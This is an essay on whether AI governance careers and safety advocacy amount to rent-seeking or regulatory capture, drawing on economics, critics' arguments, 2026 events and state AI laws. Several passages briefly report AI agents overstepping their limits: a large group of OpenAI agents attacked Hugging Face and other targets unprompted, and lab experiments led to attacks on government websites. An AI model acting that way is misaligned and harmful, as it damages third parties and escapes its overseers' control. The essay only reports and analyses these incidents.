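# AI governance as a career and an interest group: the charge of rent-seeking and the evidence

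## What AI governance work is and what rent-seeking means

AI governance is work on the rules, institutions and company practices that direct how people build and use artificial intelligence. The people who do it include lawyers who check whether a bank's chatbot complies with the law, campaigners who want Congress to restrain the most powerful models, engineers who test those models for dangerous abilities, and civil servants who draft the rules. Critics accuse people in this field of profiting from it through salaries, status, grants or rules that favour the companies close to them, and often call this rent-seeking, a term from economics. Most of the dispute is American, and it intensified in September 2026.

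"Rent-seeking" has a fairly exact meaning in economics, but "AI governance" is a looser term. Critics often fail to distinguish between governance jobs that have different funders and raise different suspicions.

### Four kinds of work

Much of AI governance happens inside ordinary companies, which pay compliance professionals to make the company's use of AI meet the law and its own rules. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries, which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ran in spring 2024. Of the respondents' organisations, 77% were working on AI governance, as were 30% of those not yet using AI. The job usually falls to an existing department, such as privacy (22% of cases), legal and compliance (22%) or IT (17%). A common task is to add questions about AI to the privacy assessments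 a company already does. Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no more staff over the following year. The IAPP sells memberships to these professionals and its co-publisher, Credo AI, sells software for the same work, so both gain if the field looks large and short of staff.

Nonprofit research and advocacy is a separate line of work. A policy advocate earns a living by arguing for or against particular AI rules, usually at a nonprofit, think tank or trade group. A safety advocate is a policy advocate whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Grants and donations fund much of this work. One funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The research group Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google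 and with government agencies, according to its *Support us* page.

Many of the donors and staff on the safety side come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can. They compare causes by how much an additional dollar or career would achieve, and many have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe ranks near the top. The movement also recruits through its website, which lists vacancies. One listing, *Technical Governance Researcher*, offers $120,000 to $200,000 for research and policy design aimed at reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

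A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or checks its safety practices. One of the best known is METR, which has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations fund METR, but the companies supply access to their models and the computing credit to run them. This creates a conflict of interest, in which someone's private interest could sway a judgment that others trust them to make. METR has a policy for reducing such conflicts and disclosing the rest. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She added that METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if the donations made up less than half its budget. According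 to METR's fundraising page, it accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, so the policy has presumably changed.

Taxpayers fund government posts, such as those of regulators, legislative staff, and advisers in ministries and agencies. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the effective altruism careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns applicants of long hours, low job security and high turnover, and adds that many posts depend on which party holds power.

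People move between these jobs. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the field into six categories, including industry and international work, and says a career may involve moving between roles. Critics therefore have some grounds for treating the field as one social world. But it is still a mistake to apply evidence about how a foundation funds a campaign group to a privacy officer at an insurance company.

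### Rent and rent-seeking

In economics, rent is income above what a person or firm would need to be paid to do the work. David Henderson's Econlib entry on the subject gives an example in which he earns $150,000 but would stay in his job for anything over $130,000, so $20,000 of his pay is rent. Asking for a raise would literally be rent-seeking, but Henderson sees nothing wrong with that because his employer can refuse. Economists, however, use the term only for lobbying the government for special privileges, which Henderson thinks would be better called "privilege seeking."

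The idea comes from Gordon Tullock's 1967 article "The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft". Economists had treated the extra money that a monopolist takes from customers as a transfer, which leaves society no poorer apart from a rather small loss on the purchases that the higher price prevents. Tullock asked what people would spend to get or stop such a transfer. Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, quotes him as saying that transfers are costly because they "lead people to employ resources in attempting to obtain or prevent such transfers". Tullock compared this to theft, where householders buy locks, thieves buy tools to open them, and the two outlays cancel out. Lobbying for or against a privilege works the same way, so his accounting covers the opponents of a rule as well as its supporters.

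Makovi objects that what counts as "waste" here depends on whose perspective one takes. A lobbyist collects the fee whether the client wins or loses, and does not regard it as wasted. Makovi argues that calling the spending a loss to society is a moral judgment in the language of economics. His objection leaves Tullock's description intact, but it matters when people use "rent-seeking" as an accusation. The accusation is that someone spends effort to gain income through rules or privileges without producing matching value, and a safety advocate would deny that their work lacks such value.

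The name "rent-seeking" came from Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), an article about import licences; Tullock had not used it. In Krueger's model, a government caps imports, so traders who hold licences can charge more and earn more than they would in farming. The difference is the rent. Others leave farming to compete for licences. They set up needless firms, build idle factory capacity because licences go to firms with capacity, travel to the capital, or hire retired officials. People keep entering the trade until the average income of everyone in it, winners and losers together, falls to the farm wage. The total rent then equals the farm wage times the number of people chasing licences, so it measures the output the country gives up. Krueger's admittedly rough estimates put rents at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and rents from import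 licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's in 1968.

To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose a law requires AI companies to hire safety auditors and allows only 90 people to do the job. Each could earn $150,000 elsewhere, in work they like equally well, but earns $200,000 as an auditor because the law keeps rivals out. The extra $50,000 is rent, which totals $4.5 million a year for all 90. Now suppose outsiders compete for these jobs by taking courses, collecting credentials and building relationships with the regulator. If 30 people do this full time and earn nothing, then 120 people share $18 million of pay. That averages $150,000 each, the same as they could earn elsewhere, so nobody else has a reason to join them. In other jobs, those 30 could have produced $4.5 million of useful work, which equals the rent.

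This arithmetic doesn't show whether the audits are worth having. If one auditor's work prevents $1 million of harm in a year, and the public ultimately bears the cost, the public comes out $800,000 ahead even with the rent, and would be $850,000 ahead without it. If the work prevents only $100,000 of harm, it costs more than it is worth even at the rent-free price of $150,000. The restriction may also be useful if it keeps out auditors who would miss a real danger. Auditors who never asked for the law still receive the rent, though they did not seek it.

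People can also seek rents in good faith. Krueger wrote that people who compete for rents "often do not perceive themselves as such". She counted earning credentials to get a desirable government job as part of that competition, even when the official takes no bribes and would have done the job for less.

### Regulatory capture, and bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry or another special interest. The idea is usually traced to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase appears nowhere in it. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want a subsidy, limits on new rivals,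 action against substitute products, or fixed prices. It can often get them because a few firms each gain a great deal, while millions of voters each lose too little to make it worth finding out. In the early 1930s, for instance, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

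Stigler extended the argument to occupations, the part of it most relevant to AI governance as a career. He held that any occupation with enough political power will try to control entry, usually through licensing. His statistical test across American states gave this modest support, but over half the coefficients were not significant, and he called the results not robust. He also wrote that a small occupation working for a single industry with few employers will have trouble getting a licensing law, because those employers can organise against it. This weakens one version of the rent-seeking charge, because auditors of frontier AI models would be in that position unless their employers wanted the law too.

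Later writers have qualified the thesis. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five core weaknesses in the article. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts a milder version of the broad insight, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes. In this version, rules that improve health or safety on balance can still hurt competition. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to close. On AI, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules that lawmakers write to constrain them. He would rather leave new technology to the general law of contract, fraud and injury.

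Capture does not explain why campaigners often want the same rule as an industry without taking its money. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. In a bootleggers-and-Baptists alliance, sincere moral campaigners and firms that would profit support the same rule, even if they never meet.

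In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added a practical test, which is to look at a rule's details more than its purpose. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday sales, not on Sunday drinking. The 1977 Clean Air Act made every new coal-fired power plant install costly scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because their western competitors lost the advantage of selling cleaner coal. Yandle's other warning signs are rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, and rules that treat newcomers more harshly than established firms.

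The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates "are undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of trying to capture regulators. It warns that established companies, under pressure from cheaper rivals, will welcome compliance costs that smaller firms cannot afford. This is a plausible account of incentives, but the institute does not identify an AI rule that a company obtained in this way. Its argument gives a reason to look for capture but does not show that it has happened.

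### Three charges that need different evidence

Critics who call AI governance rent-seeking may mean that advocates do not believe what they say. They may mean that advocates believe it, but that their jobs and funders have biased their judgment. Or they may mean that the work serves the interests of others, typically large AI companies, whatever the advocates believe.

To show insincerity, a critic needs evidence of what particular people think, such as private messages that contradict their public testimony or a position that changes when they change employers, and a funding chart doesn't provide that evidence.

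Bias is harder to establish, because a biased person can pass any test of honesty. People who fear AI are the ones who apply to work at safety nonprofits, so the staff's fear doesn't show that the job biased them. Better evidence would come from following the same people before and after they took the job, or from comparing organisations whose funders want different things. The strongest evidence would be decisions in which an organisation's financial interests conflicted with its stated mission. Conflict-of-interest policies address bias, and they can work without anyone having to decide whether the evaluator is sincere.

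To test the charge that the work serves other people's interests, one has to find out who would bear the costs of a proposed rule, which firms would gain from it, whether those firms lobbied for it, and whether it was adopted. An advocate's sincerity does not answer this charge, because the theory of bootleggers and Baptists already assumes it.

Good pay proves none of the three. Whether a $200,000 salary contains any rent depends on what else the person could earn, and Barnes complains that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. An engineer who turns down $400,000 at such a company to work for an evaluator at half the salary gives up $200,000. Under the strict definition, a committed advocate can collect more rent than a cynic in the same job. If the job pays $120,000, an advocate who would do it for $80,000 collects $40,000 in rent, while a cynic who would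 quit below $115,000 collects $5,000. Pay also doesn't show whose interests someone serves, since an unpaid volunteer can campaign for a rule that entrenches Google and a well-paid lobbyist can campaign for one that hurts it.

Proving that someone has a self-interested motive for a claim about AI does not settle whether the claim is true. Suppose an auditor who makes a living from mandatory audits reports that a model can help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The auditor gains if people believe the report, but someone with no stake in the answer can check it by running the test again. Motives matter more when nobody can do that, as with forecasts of what AI systems will do in twenty years. A listener then has to rely on the forecaster's judgment, and a financial interest is a good reason to rely on it less and to look for forecasters who have no such interest. It is not a reason to believe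 the opposite of the forecast. Even if a listener disregards a paid forecast of catastrophe entirely, the other evidence may still be alarming.

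## The charge that safety advocates are a funded network serving large AI companies

Critics from venture capital and the free-market right mostly argue that safety advocates serve large AI companies, whether or not they mean to. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology startups, made this case in mid-2023 on a podcast the firm sponsors. He used the theory of bootleggers and Baptists to criticize the bootleggers. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said, as Confino reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (2023).

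In such a cartel, a company could work in AI only if it could pay for "fleets of lawyers", hire former officials and get through long compliance checklists. Andreessen thought this would shut out startups and open-source AI, meaning models anyone can download and run. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, as a precedent. It was supposed to end the problem of banks that were too big to fail, but he said lawyers and lobbyists had helped write it and the same giant banks still dominated. He also said it was odd that AI executives were asking Congress for rules, since companies usually fight regulators. His firm declined to say which big companies he meant.

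Yandle, who devised the theory, did name companies when he applied it to AI in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. His main example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the idea and compared such a licence to a driving licence. Yandle wrote that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but that OpenAI would gain a head start if it helped set the standards that everyone else had to meet. In the theory's terms, a company that sincerely wanted regulation and also profited from it would be both Baptist and bootlegger.

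Yandle objected more to cooperation between companies and regulators than to strict rules. In a regulatory "sandbox", for example, companies and officials test new AI products together, which lets each company see what its competitors are developing. He thought fixed rules would leave more room for competition, because companies could obey them without meeting with their rivals.

The R Street Institute has developed the argument furthest. It argues that companies want protection from cheaper rivals, and that a company expecting strict rules anyway would rather help write them. It also describes strong competition, in which five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and the price of a model of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023.

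R Street also explains how a company could turn public worry to its advantage. Few lawmakers understand how AI models work, so they depend on the companies' experts, who can suggest legal definitions that push compliance costs onto other firms. Large companies already have lobbyists, but most small ones don't, and future startups can't lobby yet. Safety advocates make this easier by persuading lawmakers to think of AI mainly as a danger, which lets politicians defend a rule as a safety measure even if it enriches a company.

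But R Street's own figures on competition suggest that the leading companies had not managed to keep their rivals out, even though state legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in a year.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, wrote on X that effective altruist billionaires had funded a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that produced public distrust of AI (Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025).

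Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. She lists hundreds of them, including think tanks, university labs and blogs, and traces much of their money to a few donors. The largest by far is Moskovitz, through Open Philanthropy. The others include Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX. She puts their combined spending at more than $1 billion, including research on the risk as well as campaigning about it. In her view, the movement was built from the top down and only looks grassroots.

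If she is right, lawmakers may be overestimating how many people independently share these fears. A senator who hears the same warning from a think tank, a professor and a campaign group may count three separate judgments, even though one donor funds all three. This is a serious point even if everyone involved is honest, because a donor can choose to fund people who already agree.

Sacks went further and said the money had changed public opinion. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides the spending of a few American philanthropists. A better test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little, or check whether American opinion changed when the spending rose. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes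 about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about other dangers. If the donors' money had changed public opinion, one would expect the public to share their main fear, extinction.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on both.

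In Sacks's account, the donors are hurting the AI industry by frightening voters and the industry's customers. To argue that the donors also serve the industry, critics had to link them to an AI company. In September 2026 they pointed to Anthropic, in which both Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested.

### September 2026

On September 7, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported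 in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate supported the same bill, and Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence.

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes a thread in which the researcher Parker Thayer called the resignation post the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread the post in its first minutes, when a social network's algorithm determines how widely to show it. He said these people drew on the same funding networks as the AI companies. These included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets part of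 its money from Tallinn. Thayer also thought it too convenient that Coxon had spoken up just as radical AI legislation appeared. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, replied that someone had long been preparing the ground for a "psy op".

Thayer would have found much the same thing if nobody had planned anything. People who fear AI follow researchers at AI companies, so they would be the first to share a post like Coxon's. Better evidence of planning would be messages arranging the publicity beforehand, or a payment to Coxon. The timing also proves little, because anyone who wants to influence a bill has reason to speak while it is under discussion.

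On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

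Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as an employee so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei noted that his earlier support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture.

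Altman and Musk both welcomed the proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Musk within a week of dismissing a warning from the company's staff as a psy op. Trump's first response, on September 13, was fairly mild. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" but accepted that AI needed some regulation, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and the efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the summit of *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. In front of thousands of investors and founders, Trump promised that robots would not take over. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) connects these posts to a theory already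 spreading among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. The week before, Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop", tied to the coming elections and to the growing threat that open-source AI posed to the leading companies.

Trump's own argument does not fit that theory. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies are not asking for them to get rich. Both claims could be true only if they concern different rules or different firms. For example, a slowdown might hurt Nvidia, which sells the chips, while protecting model developers from cheaper competitors.

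Conservative media mostly took up the version of the charge in which the companies profit. Strom (2026) added in *HotAir* that the companies also wanted government bailouts (*The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*). On September 16, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). A day later, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) tied organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. Funding from an ally is weaker evidence for the charge than funding from Anthropic would be, because a donor who holds shares in the company may also have other reasons to give.

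Some people who want AI regulation were also suspicious of Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public, and argued that the industry should not police itself.

On September 21 the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it considers censorship, added a claim about careers. Its report *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) says that some AI safety experts are "regulatory migrants" who used to work against disinformation on social media. In the foundation's account, AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming results, philanthropists pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators and regulators more power. The foundation attacks METR as part of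 this argument, but its main concern is free speech. It fears that people who once decided what users could post will now decide what AI systems can tell them.

Its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of alternatives to banning Trump or restoring his account. They included holding each post back for seven days and requiring people to watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing a post that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee that advised on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI.

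This is a real case of someone moving between the two fields, but one case doesn't establish a pattern. Showing one would require the job histories of staff across the main safety organisations, and a comparison with how many came from computer science, economics or the military. Ovadya's committee also did a different job from the embedded evaluators Amodei wants, who would check for problems such as dangerous behaviour and broken safety commitments. The free-speech worry would be more serious if a law let evaluators judge a model's political answers.

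The alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley against AI regulation held, and *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) called it an unlikely but durable marriage of convenience. In November, Amodei published a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier in general.

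### From warnings to market power

The critics' combined argument is that warnings about AI make voters and politicians want rules. They say complying with a rule costs a small company about as much as a large one, so the large company can bear the cost more easily and gains customers when smaller rivals give up. Meanwhile, in their account, the advocates who gave the warnings receive grants, get jobs at evaluators and regulators, and gain standing as experts.

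The response to Coxon's post is good evidence that warnings raise the demand for rules, but warnings are not the only cause. The attack on Hugging Face in July could lead a politician who has never met a safety advocate to want tighter rules.

Suppose a new rule costs every AI company $2 million a year for lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, and 0.02% for one that takes in $10 billion. If both had a 15% profit margin before the rule, the small company goes from earning $1.5 million to losing $500,000, while the large one still earns $1.498 billion.

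So far, the large company has only lost $2 million. To come out ahead, it needs the rule to drive away competitors. If three small companies close and half their customers switch to it, it gains $15 million in revenue and $2.25 million in profit, slightly more than the rule costs. It could also raise its prices by just 0.02%, which would cover the cost if no customers left, so even a small reduction in competition could make the rule worth having. This is why critics are suspicious when a large company accepts a burden that looks expensive.

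Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that open-source developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, because the models run on other people's computers. Users can also remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. If a law required every developer to monitor its users, some open-source developers could not comply no matter how much they spent, and companies that run their models on their own servers would benefit. Ball does not conclude from these difficulties that open models should be exempt from all rules.

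A policy can benefit AI companies without benefiting safety advocates, or the reverse, so critics need separate evidence for each. A regulator with its own civil servants could entrench Google without creating any jobs at safety nonprofits. A law could also create plenty of work for evaluators while costing Google money and not increasing its market share.

### Size thresholds

Defenders of recent state laws reply that these laws mostly spare small companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties only on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies to large frontier developers with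 more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

The company with $10 million in revenue would therefore escape the main duties of both laws, so the most striking part of the critics' arithmetic doesn't apply. The same $2 million would be 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. That is 20 times the share that a $10 billion company pays, but it is unlikely to put anyone out of business. SB 53 does require any company that trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to publish some information about the model and report serious safety incidents. This could include a young company with rich investors and few customers.

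Ball doubts that thresholds based on the model itself will keep sparing small companies. Computing gets cheaper and "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news", so a fixed threshold gradually covers more models, including those of firms that may not be able to afford compliance. For example, if a training run that uses just enough computing to fall under the law costs $60 million today, and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $15 million in four years and many more companies will be able to pay for it.

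A threshold can also miss models it should cover. Ball notes that many existing thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. He would regulate the companies that build frontier models and look at everything they develop.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly do this by counting revenue. Cheaper computing doesn't affect a revenue threshold, and inflation erodes it only slowly. At 3% inflation, $500 million in ten years would be worth about $372 million in today's money. SB 53 also has a state department recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Legislators could still lower the threshold later, and critics can reasonably worry about that, but lowering it would take a new political decision.

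The fixed-cost argument works better against laws about how ordinary businesses use AI. Ball's examples are Colorado's 2024 AI law and the European Union's AI Act, which require some companies to assess risks before they use AI for certain purposes. He warns that relying too much on such rules could spread paperwork throughout the economy, when existing law already gives companies reasons to be careful. But Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination, and safety advocates are by definition more concerned with severe harm from advanced AI. It would be unfair to blame them for the costs of laws that others campaigned for.

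Amodei's proposed speed limit would slow only large companies, so thresholds don't settle whether it would help Anthropic. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a critic could take as an admission. Whether the limit protects a leader depends on its design. If it halves every company's pace, a rival that is six months behind will need a year to reach the leader's present position. If it restrains only the fastest company, rivals will catch up. A company that wanted to protect its lead would prefer the first kind of limit, so the details of a bill would be better evidence of whom it helps than its sponsors' speeches.

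### Threatened professions

Ball also argues that regulatory capture could hurt AI companies. He draws on public choice economics, which explains what regulators are likely to do by their own interests rather than by the law's intent. He accepts the usual worry that companies will shape the rules, which he says can happen without corruption when officials depend on a company's experts. But he observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. That weakens Andreessen's and R Street's case, although AI companies may behave differently.

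Ball worries more about everyone whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists. These are some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. If one agency could approve or block AI systems for every purpose, each group would know where to lobby. Lawyers, for instance, might ask the agency to require a licensed lawyer to review any legal document an AI system writes. They would then keep earning fees for work clients might no longer need them to do, which is rent in the strict sense if they could not earn as much elsewhere. Ball thinks these groups have every right to argue for their interests, but that elected legislators should decide such conflicts in the open.

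Ball's argument depends on how broad the agency's powers are. A regulator that could only test frontier models for their ability to help make biological weapons would have little to offer a bar association. Some danger would remain, because agencies sometimes acquire new powers, but that is mainly a reason to write a narrow law. Ball thinks a free society can legitimately guard against catastrophic misuse of frontier AI.

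R Street would rely on private governance, such as insurance and industry standards, and mentions credit-rating agencies as a model. They are an awkward example because, before the 2008 financial crisis, they took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top grades to many securities that later failed. Under Ball's plan, which gives government a larger role, the state would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies. These would certify AI companies that chose to join, with safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient. In return, the companies would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. That protection could be worth a great deal to Anthropic or OpenAI, and the certifiers would have a financial interest in keeping the system going.

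## The charge that safety and ethics work helps the industry avoid accountability

Under Ball's plan, AI companies could choose whether to seek certification. Many critics in civil society and AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance, think companies already have too much choice. They want more binding rules and believe safety advocates make these harder to get. In their view, talk of extinction advertises AI and draws attention and money away from the harm AI already does. They also think companies use the language of safety to argue for voluntary standards instead of laws.

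### Extinction as advertising

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warning people AI could kill everyone helps to sell it. He calls this "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech's term for criticism that relies on exaggerated claims about a technology and also spreads them. In his view, the warning implies that AI is powerful enough to deserve a huge share of society's money. It also gives a company a reason to keep building, because its staff can say that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say.

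Coxon wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be true and still work as a sales pitch. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors will pay that only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks the predictions impress investors. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, puts much of the blame on journalists, who give the companies valuable publicity by repeating figures such as Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction without asking what supports them.

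Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, also studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. This counts against his argument, because companies would probably use fear of extinction in their advertising if it attracted customers. He also describes AI as deeply unpopular, and telling people that it may kill them is unlikely to make it more popular. It is more plausible that such fear attracts investors.

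But a warning can also lower a company's value if investors expect it to lead to a law. Suppose an investor gives a company a 20% chance of building AI that does most office work, which would make it worth $5 trillion, and expects it to be worth $200 billion otherwise. The investor values the company at $1.16 trillion. If a warning from the company's own researchers raises that chance to 30%, the value rises to $1.64 trillion. But suppose the warning might also lead to a law that would halve the company's value. If the investor puts the chance of that law above about 59%, the warning lowers the company's value overall. So warnings work best as advertising when investors expect weak rules. Checking whether the companies' valuations rise after prominent warnings would be a good test.

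Seymour also thinks the danger is a fantasy. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it cannot plan to preserve itself or gain power. But software can do damage whether or not it can be said to have goals. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies over the summer that led to the attack on Hugging Face and to others on government websites in Australia and the United States. It cites a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Jones wrote a day later that loss of control was one of the industry's fears that had not come true, which is hard to reconcile with those attacks. The attacks came nowhere near causing extinction, but they make it harder to dismiss the warnings as pure hype.

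### Attention and money

The distraction argument became prominent in 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and Downing Street. After Coxon's television interview in September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse. Marcus still defended Coxon against the claim of being a Democratic operative, saying he saw no real evidence for it.

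AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, has set out the reasoning in more detail. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to longtermism, which they define as the idea that the far-future effects of what people do now should dominate decisions.

A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Counting 100 trillion people who might live later, it saves another 100 million, far more than any campaign against biased hiring software could match. Loi and colleagues reply that such probabilities are experts' guesses about something that has never happened, unlike the known odds of a coin flip. They also argue that no number of future lives can simply cancel a living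 person's rights, and they suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracies until countries can no longer cooperate against any threat, but longtermists give that route to collapse much less attention.

This is a good criticism of longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. If he is right, the expected number of deaths is at least 800 million, even without counting future generations. This argument depends on whether 10% is a sensible estimate, so the objection to guesswork matters even more.

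Loi and colleagues also argue that a focus on extinction would suit the companies, because the danger never affects their profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. That may be true of funding research on distant risks, but mandatory audits or a speed limit on AI development would cost a company money even if no catastrophe ever came.

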